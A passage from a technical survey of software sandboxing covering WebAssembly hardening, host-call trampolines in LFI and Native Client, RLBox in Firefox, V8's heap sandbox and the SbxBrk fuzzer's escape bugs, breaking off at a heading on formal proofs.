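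| xalancbmk (C++) | 1,534 | 77 | 1,141 | 3,893 |
| omnetpp (C++) | 357 | 79 | 275 | 1,631 |
| perlbench (C) | 38 | 31 | 348 | 93 |

WebAssembly did much worse on the two C++ programs, probably because many C++ types become `i32`. It did better on perlbench when measured by the size of the largest group. The comparison is approximate because the native figures come from the 2006 versions of these programs and the WebAssembly figures come from the 2017 versions.

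An engineer who worked on WebAssembly in Firefox replied to the paper in wingolog's *on "binary security of webassembly"* (2020), arguing that extra defences cannot make a program with memory bugs safe and are unnecessary for one written in a memory-safe language. The engineer therefore advised developers to avoid shipping unsafe programs, or at least not to give them access to `eval`. The engineer also conceded that the extra defences have some marginal value, because running C and C++ is a primary goal of WebAssembly. Restricting imports would stop the attacks that used `document.write` and `exec`, but it would help less against the third, because many useful programs need to write files.

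### Defences added since 2020

Stack canaries are now available for some WebAssembly programs. *Securing Stack Smashing Protection in WebAssembly Applications* (Michaud, Pipereau and colleagues, 2024) examined the version in LLVM and wasi-libc, the C library for WASI programs. That version did not cover programs for browsers or Node.js. Canaries detected 60% of the overflows in the stack-overflow cases of the Juliet suite, a collection of deliberately faulty C programs. A canary misses an overflow that stops before reaching it, and it does not protect the heap.

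Michaud and colleagues found two ways around these canaries. First, the program keeps a reference copy of the canary's random value in linear memory, where a long enough overflow can sometimes reach it. An attacker can then overwrite both with the same value, and the check passes. Second, if the engine cannot supply a random number, the C library uses a predictable value instead. This happened in two of the six engines tested when the researchers blocked Linux's usual random-number call.

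Their fix keeps the reference copy in a WebAssembly global variable, outside linear memory, and stops the program at startup if no random number is available. It detected as many overflows as the original. They published it in their own versions of LLVM and wasi-libc.

LLVM has also changed the order of data in linear memory. Its linker, the tool that assembles the final module, used to put constants and other static data first, then the stack, then the heap. The stack grows towards lower addresses, so a program whose functions called themselves too many times could overwrite its constants without warning. The linker now puts the stack first, so such a program runs off the start of linear memory and traps.

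whitequark's *[lld][WebAssembly] `--stack-first` should be the default for wasm-ld* proposed this change and noted that Rust and Zig already used this order. The default stack was only 64 KiB, and stack canaries were still off by default. LLVM adopted the new order in *[lld][WebAssembly] Default to --stack-first (#166998)*, which Schuff (2025) approved on November 7.

The new order stops a stack that grows too large, but not a stack buffer that overflows towards higher addresses. Michaud and colleagues found that with this order, a buffer overflow could reach the canary's reference copy. Moving that copy out of linear memory therefore matters more now than it did when LLVM put static data first.

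Other defences depend on the developer. Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, can add control-flow checks to WebAssembly programs, based on C++ types that the `call_indirect` check cannot tell apart. *Fuzzm* (Lehmann, Torp and Pradel, 2021) presents a tool that adds checks to a finished WebAssembly program and runs it on many generated inputs to find bugs before release. A proposal to let guests control memory protection was still at the first stage of standardization in 2025, according to whitequark.

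### What WebAssembly 3.0 changes

WebAssembly 3.0 adds 64-bit memories, which browsers limit to 16 GB, and lets one module use several linear memories directly. Each load or store instruction specifies its memory, so an overflow in one memory cannot reach another. Lehmann and colleagues had suggested separate memories for the stack, the heap and constants. The memory for constants would in effect be read-only if no store instruction specified it.

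Dividing a C program's data among several memories is hard. A C function may receive a pointer to the stack in one call and to the heap in the next, but each load instruction must specify a single memory. The compiler would have to make several copies of the function or copy the data between memories. An ordinary C program therefore gains no protection just by running on a newer engine.

Garbage collection has a larger effect for other languages. A program can now create structures and arrays outside linear memory, and the engine frees them when the program no longer needs them. The program refers to these objects through references, which it cannot make from numbers, so a buffer overflow in linear memory cannot change an object or forge a reference to one. Java, Kotlin, Dart and several other languages use this feature, while C and C++ programs generally remain in linear memory. The engine's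 garbage collector becomes part of the trusted computing base. Wasmtime reserves a separate region for these objects, by default with the same 4 GiB size and guard pages as a linear memory.

Function references can also carry an exact type. The new instruction `call_ref` uses such a reference, so the engine can skip the table lookup that `call_indirect` performs at run time. It can also skip the run-time type check, because validation has already established the type. This makes calls faster, but their safety depends more heavily on correct validation.

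Exceptions let a program leave a function early and continue in a handler further up the chain of calls. Compilers targeting WebAssembly previously had to emulate exceptions, often by calling out to JavaScript. In WebAssembly 3.0, handlers are part of the module's nested blocks, and validation checks them like other code, so an exception cannot transfer control to an arbitrary address. C++ programs can now use exceptions without relying on the host.

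Rossberg reported in September 2025 that most major browsers already supported WebAssembly 3.0. Support is less uniform outside browsers. Wasmtime's documentation lists multiple memories as on by default, as well as exceptions unless the host uses Winch. It lists 64-bit memories as off by default and notes that they have had little use and may have bugs.

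## How sandboxed code calls its host

A guest confined to its own memory can compute, but it has to call the host to access files, get the time or receive more input. Every sandbox therefore has a few fixed places where the guest can enter trusted code. When the guest is a library, the host also calls the guest's functions.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose an LFI guest on ARM64 opens a file. Its C library would normally use the system-call instruction `svc`. According to LLVM's documentation, the compiler replaces that instruction with four others:

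```
mov  x26, x30
ldur x30, [x27, #-8]
blr  x30
add  x30, x27, w26, uxtw
```

The first instruction saves the guest's return address in a temporary register. The second reads the runtime's address from a table just below the sandbox region, whose base is in `x27`. The third calls that address and leaves the address of the fourth instruction in `x30`, so the runtime can return there. The fourth restores the guest's return address and guards it.

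This load briefly puts a host address in `x30`, which must otherwise always hold an address in the region. As Yedidia explains, the verifier permits the load only if `blr x30` comes immediately after it. A guest that jumps straight to the `blr` stays in its own region, because `x30` still holds an address there. The table is read-only, so the guest cannot change it.

The 2024 version kept this table in the first page of the region. A guard turns a null pointer into the region's first address, so reading through one could return part of the table instead of stopping the program. To prevent this, Yedidia and colleagues moved the table to the page below the region.

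The runtime then does the following:

1. Save the guest's registers and switch to a stack outside the guest's region.
2. Check the arguments, including whether the guest may use the directory it named.
3. Make the real system call.
4. Put the result in a register, restore the guest's stack and other registers, and jump back.

Native Client keeps its entry points inside the guest's region, in the 64 KB before the guest's code. The first 4 KB are inaccessible, to catch null pointers, and the rest holds trusted code. This code includes trampolines, which are short sequences that carry control across the boundary. Each trampoline starts at an address that is a multiple of 32, because the guest's computed jumps can land only on such addresses. The trampoline resets the segment registers that confine the guest, which the guest's own code may not do, and switches to a trusted stack that other guest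 threads cannot reach.

The guest must not be able to run the springboard, the code that returns control from the runtime to the guest. Yee and colleagues put a `hlt` instruction at the address divisible by 32 and the springboard after it. A guest that jumps to that address stops, but the runtime can jump past the `hlt`.

### Calling a function inside the sandbox

A library can be unsafe to call even when its memory accesses are confined. Compilers rely on the convention that a function restores certain registers before it returns. *Isolation Without Taxation* (Kolosick, Narayan et al., 2021) describes a browser that keeps the address of its screen buffer in one of these registers, `r12`, while it calls a font library. A compromised library can return with a different address in `r12`. The browser then copies the library's output to that address, so the attacker controls both the data and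 the destination, even though the library never writes outside the sandbox.

Registers can also leak secrets, such as an encryption key the browser was using just before the call. If the browser and the library share a stack, the library may be able to read or change the browser's data there. Most sandboxes prevent these problems by saving the registers that the guest must preserve, clearing the others and giving the guest its own stack.

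That work can take longer than the guards do. Kolosick and colleagues timed font rendering in a 32-bit build of Firefox. It took 1,441 milliseconds without a sandbox and 2,399 milliseconds with conventional trampolines but no memory confinement.

Kolosick and colleagues found that WebAssembly code can do without most of this work. A correctly compiled WebAssembly function restores the registers it must preserve, returns to its caller and never reads a register it has not set. The host can therefore call it almost like an ordinary function. Calling it this way made sandboxed font rendering 10% faster. A small, simple image took up to 29.7% longer to render with the heavier trampolines. They say the improvement allowed Mozilla to ship its sandboxed font library.

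The lighter calls depend on the compiler following these rules, so the researchers wrote VeriZero, a verifier that checks that the finished machine code follows them. It accepted the Firefox libraries they tested and caught all nine bugs they had planted in other programs.

### What a guest may ask for

Native Client's runtime offers memory, threads and a few other basic services. Its file operations work only on communication channels and read-only web content. A guest that needs the network must access it through JavaScript, under the browser's usual restrictions.

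LFI's runtime instead imitates part of Linux, so existing libraries need few changes. In the 2025 LLVM discussion, a reader found that every library could make any system call the runtime implemented. The developers replied that this was the development version and that Android would get a much smaller set. The runtime had no separate policy for each library, so a developer had to change its code to change the set.

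WebAssembly's WASI lets the host control which resources each guest can use. Suppose the host opens the directory `/home/ana/photos` and passes it to a guest as handle 3. The guest can then request `cat.jpg` in directory 3, and the runtime looks up 3 in that guest's handle table. If the guest passes handle 4 and the table has no such entry, the call fails. A handle that identifies a resource and permits its use is called a capability.

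The runtime still has to reject names like `../taxes.pdf` and symbolic links that lead out of the directory. A mistake in any one call can defeat the scheme. Researchers have built a WebAssembly runtime with machine-checked proofs that such checks are correct.

| | Native Client | LFI | WASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to local files | none | Linux-style names, which the runtime can refuse | names relative to a directory handle |
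| Network | through JavaScript | whatever the runtime allows | only what the host provides |
| Where the host sets the limits | in the runtime's fixed set of calls | in the runtime's code | in the handles and imports it gives each guest |

Capabilities also help prevent the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using its authority for a program that has less. For example, a host function might save a picture under any file name the guest supplies. The guest cannot open the host's configuration file itself, but it could pass that file's name to the function, which would overwrite the file. If the function instead requires a directory handle from the guest's table, the guest can only name places it already has permission to use. WASI does not protect a host that adds an unsafe function of its own to the standard ones.

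Yee and colleagues wrote that a trusted storage service for Native Client guests must treat them as untrusted, and might limit each guest's disk use and confine it to one directory.

### Passing strings and records

WebAssembly functions originally exchanged only numbers. A C program can pass a string as an address and a length, but the address is meaningful only within the guest's own linear memory. The component model solves this by describing functions with richer types, such as strings, lists and records. A component wraps one or more modules and never exposes their memory to other components. WASI has been based on the component model since version 0.2 in 2024.

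Suppose component A passes the word "café" to component B. In the UTF-8 encoding the word takes five bytes, and A has stored it at address 0x2000. The engine then does the following:

1. Check that the five bytes starting at 0x2000 are inside A's memory.
2. Ask B's allocation function for space.
3. Check that the space B returned is inside B's memory.
4. Copy the text and check that it is valid. If B uses UTF-16, convert it, which makes it eight bytes long.
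5. Call B's function with the new address and length.

The conversion code must handle each field of a record in the same way, because a record may contain strings or lists stored elsewhere. This code can access both memories, which neither component can, so it belongs to the trusted computing base. If it skipped the third step, a hostile B could return an address near the end of its memory and make the engine write past the end. Flaws in string conversion became known in 2026.

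Files and other resources cross the sandbox boundary as numeric handles. When one sandboxed module passes a resource to another, the engine adds an entry to the recipient's own handle table, so the recipient cannot obtain the resource by guessing the sender's number.

### Trusting what the guest returns

An application that has always trusted a library usually uses its results without checking them. When Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues sandboxed Firefox's media libraries, they found that these unchecked results could undo the sandbox's protection (*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, 2020). They left out many of the necessary checks themselves and discovered some of the omissions only after building a tool to find them.

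Pointers and lengths are the most obvious danger. The host can access all of the process's memory, so if it follows a guest's pointer without checking it, the guest can use the host to reach memory outside the sandbox. The host must also convert a WebAssembly guest's pointers to machine addresses. If linear memory starts at machine address 0x500000000, the guest's pointer 0x1000 refers to 0x500001000. Developers easily miss pointers that are several levels deep in a data structure.

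LFI's pointers need no conversion, which makes sharing data simpler but no safer. A reader in the LLVM discussion asked what would happen if a sandboxed function returned a record containing a pointer to the host's memory. LFI's guards would not help, because the host, not the sandboxed code, would follow the pointer. Developers who use LFI Bind, from Android's source tree, still have to check the data that sandboxed functions return.

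A guest can also change a value in shared memory after the host checks it but before the host uses it. The host can prevent this by copying the value into its own memory, then checking and using the copy.

### An image decoder with RLBox

Narayan and colleagues built RLBox, a C++ library that uses the compiler to find these mistakes. RLBox marks every value from the guest as tainted. A program can copy a tainted value or do arithmetic with it, but the result is tainted too. A program that branches on a tainted value, or passes one to code that takes an ordinary value, does not compile until the developer adds a check.

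One of their examples comes from Firefox's JPEG decoder, which receives an image row by row from the library libjpeg. In simplified form, the original code was:

```
while (info.row < info.height) {
    destination = image + info.row * info.width;
    write one row of pixels to destination
}
```

For an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high, Firefox's buffer holds 307,200 pixels, and the last row starts at pixel 306,560. Libjpeg can change the memory that holds the record `info`. Suppose Firefox reads the row number as 479 and checks that it is below 480. A compromised libjpeg then changes the row number to 1,000,000 from another thread. Firefox reads it again to calculate the destination, gets pixel 640,000,000, and writes far outside the buffer. Libjpeg could also defeat the check without a race by raising the height.

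Converting this code to RLBox takes several steps:

1. Allocate `info` in the guest's region with `sandbox_malloc`, so libjpeg can still use it. Its fields are now tainted.
2. Call libjpeg's functions through `sandbox_invoke`, which taints their results.
3. Compile the program. The compiler rejects the loop because its condition and destination depend on tainted values.
4. Freeze the row number. RLBox copies it into Firefox's memory and makes sure that the original has not changed when Firefox uses it.
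5. Check that the row starts no later than pixel 306,560, using Firefox's own record of the buffer's size.

The pixels themselves need no check, since any value is a valid colour. A compromised decoder can still display the wrong picture.

Libjpeg also calls Firefox when it needs more data. The original decoder stored the address of one of Firefox's objects in `info` and read it back during this call. An attacker could substitute the address of a fake object and make Firefox run code of the attacker's choice. RLBox does not let the program give the library a host pointer, so the developers kept the address in Firefox's own per-thread memory. The host must register every function that the guest may call, and can unregister a function when calling it would no longer be safe.

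RLBox finds the places that need checks, but developers have to write the checks, and an incorrect one still leaves a vulnerability. Developers can also deliberately bypass RLBox's types with C++ casts. For six libraries, RLBox identified 100 places where Firefox had to check data, and 35 different checks covered them, each a few lines long. Converting a library took a little over two days on average and added about 180 lines of code. Narayan and colleagues found writing the checks the hardest part, because it requires understanding what the library's data means.

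In the LLVM discussion, LFI's developers recommended RLBox for C++ programs and said they were looking for methods that work in other languages and take less effort. One participant argued that a low-level sandbox should only provide a way to allocate memory inside it and should leave checking data to separate tools.

### RLBox in Firefox

The prototype sandboxed six libraries for images, video, audio and decompression. Narayan and colleagues tried it with Native Client's form of SFI and with separate processes, and loaded 11 websites:

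| | SFI | Separate processes |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in page loading time | 3% | 13% |
| Increase in peak memory | 25% | 18% |
| Time for an empty call | 0.22 microseconds | 0.47 or 7.4 microseconds |

An empty call without a sandbox took 0.02 microseconds. The waiting process keeps a processor core busy in the faster process measurement and sleeps in the slower one. The prototype switched between these two ways of waiting and reserved a core for the sandboxes. A simpler version that always let waiting processes sleep and reserved no core increased loading time by 167%.

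Individual images slowed more than whole pages did. With SFI, most JPEG images took 23% to 32% longer to decode, and heavily compressed ones took about 80% longer. These decode so quickly that the difference was less than 1.5 milliseconds.

The prototype used separate sandboxes for different libraries, websites and types of content. A malicious picture from one site therefore could not affect a picture from another, even if libjpeg decoded both.

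The version that Mozilla released used WebAssembly because Google was retiring Native Client. Mozilla first sandboxed the font library Graphite, in Firefox 74 for Linux and Firefox 75 for Mac in 2020. Graphite's own code ran 85% slower in a test that repeatedly laid out text, and Firefox's font rendering overall ran 50% slower. The researchers considered the slowdown imperceptible in practice, since pages usually spend much longer waiting for the network and for media.

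According to Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021), Firefox 95 extended the sandbox to all platforms in December 2021. It covered Graphite, the spell checker Hunspell and the audio library Ogg, and Firefox 96 added the XML parser Expat and the font decompressor Woff2. None of these is an image decoder, so the JPEG results come only from the prototype. Mozilla wrote that some components don't suit this method because they share too much memory with the rest of the browser or are too sensitive to slowdowns. Mozilla also began paying researchers who could bypass the sandbox, even if they had found no bug in the sandboxed library.

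### What a crossing costs today

Yedidia and Garfinkel measured the main alternatives on a Pixel 7 phone:

| Operation | Processor cycles | Nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary function call | 2 | 0.7 |
| Call into an LFI sandbox | 74 | 23 |
| System call | 358 | 130 |
| Switch between processes | 15,770 | 6,807 |

A call into the sandbox takes 37 times as many cycles as an ordinary call, and a process switch takes over 200 times as many as a sandbox call. If a program calls a decoder once for each of an image's 480 rows, the calls take about 11 microseconds with LFI. With a separate process, they take at least 3.3 milliseconds, assuming only one switch per call. Wahbe and colleagues found a similar gap in 1993 when they compared sandbox calls with pipes. Google estimates that using separate processes adds roughly 50% overhead to audio encoding on Android.

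LFI also speeds up some requests to the operating system. On a Google cloud server, Yedidia timed a request that does no work at 26 nanoseconds in LFI, 160 in Linux, and 12,019 in gVisor, a sandbox that passes system calls to another process. LFI's runtime handles this request itself. Opening a file would take longer because the runtime also has to make a Linux system call.

### Limits on time and memory

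LFI's runtime sets a timer to keep a guest from running forever. When the timer goes off, the operating system interrupts the guest, and the runtime decides which guest to run next. The guest's code needs no extra instructions for this.

WebAssembly engines can also build the limit into the code they compile. Wasmtime offers two methods. In the first, called fuel, the host gives the guest a fixed number of units, and the compiled code subtracts roughly one for each WebAssembly instruction. A guest with 1,000,000 units that repeats a five-instruction loop traps after about 200,000 iterations. The guest stops at the same point on every machine, which is useful when several computers must agree on a result, but the counting slows the program down.

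With the second method, the host increases a shared counter at regular intervals, such as every ten milliseconds. The guest's code compares the counter with a deadline at the start of each function and on each pass through a loop. This is faster than counting instructions, but the guest may stop at a different point each time it runs. When the deadline passes, the host can end the guest, or pause it and let another guest run.

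Neither method interrupts a host function. While a host function waits for a network reply, the guest executes no instructions and uses no fuel, so the host function needs its own time limit in case the reply never comes. Stopping a guest in the middle of a change can leave its data inconsistent, so discarding that guest and starting a new one is usually safest.

Memory limits are simpler because the guest has to request more memory. A WebAssembly module can declare a maximum size for its linear memory, and the host can set a lower one. If the guest requests too much, `memory.grow` returns −1 and the guest keeps running with the memory it already has. An LFI guest can never use more than its 4 GiB region, and the runtime can refuse requests well before the guest reaches that limit.

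These limits do not cover memory that the host uses on the guest's behalf. Each open file or queued message takes up space outside the sandbox, so a guest with a small linear memory can still exhaust the host's memory by opening thousands of files. The host has to limit open files and queued messages separately.

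## V8's heap sandbox removes pointers from memory an attacker can corrupt

Firefox can put a font library in a WebAssembly sandbox because the library does one job and has a clear interface. A JavaScript engine is much more closely tied to the browser, and Bars and colleagues write that developers can hardly split one into separately sandboxed parts. V8 runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Chrome and every other Chromium-based browser, and in Node.js, Electron and Cloudflare's workerd. Its heap sandbox keeps the engine in one piece and protects the rest of the process from corruption in the heap, the memory where V8 keeps a script's objects.

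### Compiler errors that a safe language cannot prevent

V8 first translates a script into bytecode, compact instructions that an interpreter carries out. It then compiles frequently used functions into machine code while the script runs. To make that code fast, the compiler removes checks that seem unnecessary. Groß (2025), in *JS Engine Security in 2025*, shows how this can go wrong with a function much like this one:

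```
function pick(i, m) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= list.length) return;
    return Number(m) * list[i];
}
```

The compiler would normally check that `i` is in range just before reading `list[i]`. The function has already compared `i` with the length, so the compiler deletes its own check as redundant. But `Number(m)` can run code from the script. If an attacker passes an object that empties the list when V8 converts it to a number, the function reads past the end of the list. If the compiler makes the same mistake before a write, the script can overwrite other objects on the heap.

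V8's developers wrote in April 2024 that this simple pattern had mostly disappeared, but subtler logic errors still lead to memory corruption. Every Chrome exploit that Google caught attackers using from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, the process that displays a web page. The bug was in V8 in 60% of cases.

Rust would not prevent these errors, because a compiler written in Rust can still leave a necessary check out of the machine code. Memory tagging would not help much either. This hardware feature stops an access when a small tag on the pointer differs from the tag on the memory, but scripts can discover tags through side channels, such as timing differences in the processor. V8's shortened pointers also have no room for tags, so all objects in the heap would need the same tag, and the hardware could not distinguish between them.

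Turning off V8's compilers would remove only about half of its exploited bugs. The others were in parts such as the interpreter, the parser and the garbage collector, which frees unused objects. Demanding calculations would also run 1.5 to 10 times slower, or worse, without the compilers.

### Offsets and tables instead of pointers

The heap sandbox is built on the assumption that a script will sometimes corrupt the heap. V8 reserves a region of 1 TiB, or 2⁴⁰ bytes, and keeps most JavaScript and WebAssembly objects there. The stack, the compiled machine code, the bytecode and the browser's own C++ objects stay outside. The stack must stay outside because it contains return addresses, which are raw pointers.

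Nothing in the region may contain a raw pointer. An object there refers to other data in one of these ways:

| Target | What the object stores | What a corrupted value can select |
|---|---|---|
| Another object in V8's 4 GB main heap | 32-bit offset from the start of that heap | any address in the main heap |
| A buffer elsewhere in the region | 40-bit offset from the start of the region | any address in the region |
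| A browser object outside the region | index into the external pointer table | another entry in that table |
| Bytecode or other trusted V8 data | index into the trusted pointer table | another entry in that table |

The tables are outside the region, so an attacker who corrupts the heap cannot change the pointers in them. They work much like WASI's handle tables. Each entry also records the type of its target, so a corrupted index cannot make V8 treat one kind of object as another.

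Without the sandbox, an `ArrayBuffer`, the JavaScript object for a block of raw bytes, holds the full address of those bytes. The sandbox replaces that address with a 40-bit offset from the start of the region, stored in the upper part of a 64-bit field. If the region starts at 0xa38000000000, as in Groß's example, and the bytes are 0x200000 further on, the offset is 0x200000. To find the bytes, V8 shifts the field right by 24 bits and adds the start of the region.

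Now an attacker uses a compiler bug to overwrite the field with 0x7f0012345678, the address of something on the stack:

| | Without the sandbox | With the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Field before the attack | 0xa38000200000 | 0x200000000000 |
| Address V8 uses | 0xa38000200000 | 0xa38000200000 |
| Field after the attack | 0x7f0012345678 | 0x7f0012345678 |
| Address V8 uses | 0x7f0012345678 | 0xa380007f0012 |

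Without the sandbox, the script could now change the stack by writing to the buffer, but the sandbox makes the write land elsewhere in the region, which the attacker could already corrupt. The shift leaves only 40 bits of whatever number the attacker chooses, so the resulting address is always inside the region. V8 also has to limit the buffer's length, because a corrupted 64-bit length would let a script reach far beyond the region. In 2024 the limit was 32 GB.

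V8 similarly keeps table indexes within bounds. In an example from its design document for the external pointer table, the table reserves 128 MB of address space, enough for 2²⁴ entries of eight bytes. An object stores index 0x123 as 0x12300, and V8 shifts it right by eight bits before using it. Even the largest 32-bit value, 0xFFFFFFFF, becomes 0xFFFFFF, the index of the last possible entry, so V8 doesn't need to compare the index with the size of the table.

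### What the attacker is assumed to control

In V8's threat model, the attacker already controls the whole region, even while V8 is using it in another thread. The version in V8's current documentation also gives the attacker read access to memory outside the region, for example through side channels. The sandbox therefore tries to prevent only writes outside the region and, like the lower-overhead settings of LFI, does not keep the rest of the process's memory secret.

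V8's own C++ code still reads objects in the region, but it can't rely on ordinary assumptions about them because an attacker may have changed them. V8's developers give the example of a function that lists an object's properties. It reads the total number of properties, creates a list of that length in trusted memory, and then copies in the names of the properties stored directly in the object. Normally, the number stored directly cannot exceed the total. But both numbers are in the region, so an attacker can set the total to 3 and the number stored directly to 1,000. Without an explicit check, the function would then write past the end of the list.

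According to V8's developers, nearly all the sandbox bugs known in April 2024 were of this simple kind. Safer languages, hardened C++ libraries and memory tagging can prevent many of them, but not the compiler errors that first let an attacker corrupt the heap. The developers therefore hoped the sandbox would become easier to defend than V8 itself. This is the strongest argument for the design, although they acknowledged they had little data on sandbox bugs.

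### Overhead and deployment

V8's developers measured a slowdown of about 1% or less from the sandbox on the browser benchmarks Speedometer and JetStream. Decoding an offset takes a shift and an addition, and using a table entry takes about one extra load. The sandbox that Sharma and colleagues derived from LFI slowed Firefox much more. However, because it guards the engine's machine instructions, it can confine the engine's C++ code, which V8's sandbox has to trust.

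By April 2024, 64-bit Chrome had included the sandbox by default for about two years on Android, ChromeOS, Linux, macOS and Windows. 32-bit systems lack the address space it needs. Developers choose whether to include the sandbox when they build V8 and cannot enable it later. Bars and colleagues count applications based on Node.js and Electron among those it protects, but they do not report how either project builds V8. They also describe the sandbox as the most widely deployed SFI system, a claim that is best supported for Chromium-based browsers.

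### How SbxBrk searches for escapes

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find bugs. Ordinary JavaScript fuzzers generate scripts to find bugs that corrupt the heap. Bars and colleagues wanted to find bugs that let an attacker who already controls the heap write outside it. Their tool, SbxBrk, changes the data that V8 reads from the sandbox rather than the scripts.

SbxBrk first has to find the loads that might read this data. For V8's C++ code, an addition to the compiler examines each load and skips those that can only read the stack or global variables. This reduced the number of loads to monitor from 1,430,287 to 742,225. V8 generates its remaining machine code with its own assembler, where SbxBrk monitors every load because it cannot easily tell which ones are safe. While V8 runs a script, SbxBrk does the following:

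1. Before each monitored load, check whether the address is in the region. If not, let the load proceed.
2. Take the next mask, a string of bits, from the fuzzer's input.
3. Flip the bits of the stored value wherever the mask has a 1, and write the result back to memory.
4. Let V8 load the changed value.

If V8 is about to read a length of 100 (0x64) and the mask is 0x10000, V8 gets 65,636 (0x10064) instead. A mask of zero changes nothing, and SbxBrk starts with every mask at zero because too many changes at once would make V8 stop early. Later loads from the same address also get the changed value, unless another mask changes it again.

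SbxBrk also records which parts of V8's code each run reaches. When a set of masks leads to code that no earlier run reached, SbxBrk keeps those masks and tries variations of them. It detects bugs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports invalid memory accesses. The researchers changed AddressSanitizer to continue after an out-of-bounds read, because in at least two cases such a read came just before an out-of-bounds write.

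SbxBrk needed two of these design choices to find security bugs. It found none in ten three-day runs without coverage. It also found none when it began changing data during V8's start-up, which reads from the region 193,639 times before the first line of the script runs, so the final version waits until start-up is over.

No other fuzzer targeted this boundary, so Bars and colleagues built one for comparison. They added about 350 lines to Fuzzilli, Google's JavaScript fuzzer, so that its scripts could call V8's memory corruption API, a testing feature that can change any byte in the region. SbxBrk and the extended Fuzzilli each ran ten times for three days with 384 worker processes. SbxBrk reached 16% more code and found six bugs. The extended Fuzzilli found one bug, which SbxBrk also found. The researchers acknowledge that their version of Fuzzilli was not sophisticated, so the result mainly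 shows that simple methods miss most of these bugs.

### The 19 bugs

Further fuzzing brought the total to 19. Google fixed 17 and marked two as duplicates of bugs it already knew about. Grouped by the causes that Bars and colleagues describe, they are:

| Cause | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V8 reads a value twice and gets different answers | 4 | sorting an array that another thread shrinks |
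| A huge length or malformed number makes a calculation overflow | 4 | `JSON.stringify` on a string with a corrupted length |
| A field holds a value the program does not define | 4 | an invalid message number |
| Other text or number data overflows a buffer | 4 | comparing very long strings |
| V8 uses memory after freeing it | 2 | serializing an error object |
| V8 uses a table index without checking it | 1 | setting up a block of heap memory |

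In the sorting bug, V8 reads the number of elements in an array, say 1,000 of one byte each. It then reads the array's size in bytes and makes a copy of that size in trusted memory. If another thread changes the size to 10 between the two reads, V8 copies 10 bytes but sorts 1,000, rearranging 990 bytes of trusted memory beyond the copy.

The undefined values come from enums, C++ types with a fixed list of named values. Several V8 functions handled every value on the list but no others, and an attacker could write other numbers into the field. Google opened a general task to fix this kind of bug after Bars and colleagues reported it.

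Whether an attacker can exploit the unchecked table index depends on how the C++ compiler translates V8. The source code stores an index in the region and uses it on the next line. An optimizing compiler will probably keep a copy in a register, where the attacker cannot change it. Without optimization, V8 reads the index back from the region, so the attacker can change it first and redirect the write that follows. When the researchers built V8 with two versions of LLVM six months apart, 2.84% of the source lines that loaded data compiled to a different number of loads. Changing the compiler can therefore create or hide a sandbox escape without any change to V8's source code.

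### Implementation bugs and design flaws

In nearly all 19 cases, trusted code used data from the region carelessly. The bugs show how much the design depends on a large body of C++ code written before anyone treated heap data as untrusted. They aren't evidence of a general flaw in replacing pointers with offsets and table indexes.

The count of 19 bugs is a poor measure of how many remain. SbxBrk can only test code that its scripts reach, and the researchers did not report out-of-bounds reads, which Google does not count as escapes. Some of the bugs may be of little use against Chrome. The unchecked index appeared in an unoptimized build, and one of the use-after-free bugs involved a function in d8, V8's standalone test program. An attacker would also first need a separate bug to corrupt the heap.

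Other bugs threaten the sandbox without separate heap corruption. V8 keeps bytecode outside the sandbox so that attackers cannot alter it, but V8 itself can produce faulty bytecode. Groß describes two such bugs that Google's AI system Big Sleep found in 2025. In one, V8's parser and bytecode compiler produced different counts of how many times a function could pause, so V8 could resume the function in the middle of an instruction. An attacker could get past the sandbox with that bug alone. V8's documentation now lists a simple verifier that checks whether bytecode is safe to run.

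### Whether Google treats it as a security boundary

Google has moved towards treating the heap sandbox as a security boundary, but has not called it a complete one. In April 2024, V8's developers compared the version in Chrome 123 to a beta release. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still described it as "still not yet considered a full security boundary" in a version from after November 2024. A year later, Groß put the software sandbox at about version 0.95, with most design problems solved but implementation bugs remaining.

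Chromium's 2026 guidance also suggests that Google does not fully rely on the heap sandbox. The *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* still rate memory corruption in V8 as high severity and do not list the sandbox among the protections that lower a rating. If Google fully relied on the sandbox, corruption that stayed inside it would presumably be rated as less serious. *Security for Agents*, written for AI tools that look for bugs, does make this distinction. It calls escapes from the sandbox "very valuable bugs" and corruption inside it less valuable.

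Google began paying for sandbox escapes on April 4, 2024, according to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*. That November it widened the programme to cover any memory corruption outside the sandbox, paying $5,000 for demonstrating such corruption and $20,000 for an attacker-controlled write. Researchers may use the memory corruption API, so they do not need to find a heap bug first.

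Those amounts may have changed since. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reported in 2026 that Google had cut its base reward for Chrome memory-safety bugs to $500, with higher payments for bugs that are easier to reach or exploit. AI tools had caused a large increase in bug reports. By March, Chrome had received more reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

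People were still finding sandbox escapes in 2026. In April, *V8 Sandbox Bypass* (saelo, 2026) described one in the code that divides very large integers. V8 kept temporary results inside the sandbox, where another thread could change them during the calculation. The fix moved them outside, as Google had already done for a similar bug in multiplication.

An attacker who escapes the heap sandbox still does not control the whole computer, because Chrome's renderer runs in a separate process that the operating system restricts. A typical attack therefore now needs a V8 bug, a heap sandbox bug and a way out of the process, according to *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024).

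Google also has a prototype that uses Intel's memory protection keys to stop V8's compiled code and interpreter from writing outside the region. If the compiler produced faulty machine code that tried to do so, the processor would raise a fault. V8's C++ functions and garbage collector would keep full access to memory, so they would still have to check everything they read from the region. Groß considers Intel's keys fairly limited and expects more from a feature planned for Arm processors.

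## Formal proofs that a sandbox holds

SbxBrk found 19 bugs at the boundary of V8's heap sandbox, but fuzzing cannot show that none are left. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program or design has a precisely stated property, and a computer checks every step of the proof. The result applies to every possible input, provided the proof's assumptions are true.

A proof about a sandbox can cover any of four parts:

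- **The rules:** a guest that follows them cannot leave its region.
- **The verifier:** it accepts only guests that follow the rules.
- **The compiler:** it produces only confined machine code.
- **The runtime:** its services give the guest no access beyond what the host allows.

A proof about machine code also needs a model of the processor, a precise description of what each instruction does. If the model is wrong, a guest can be unsafe even though the proof is correct.

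### Early proofs for x86

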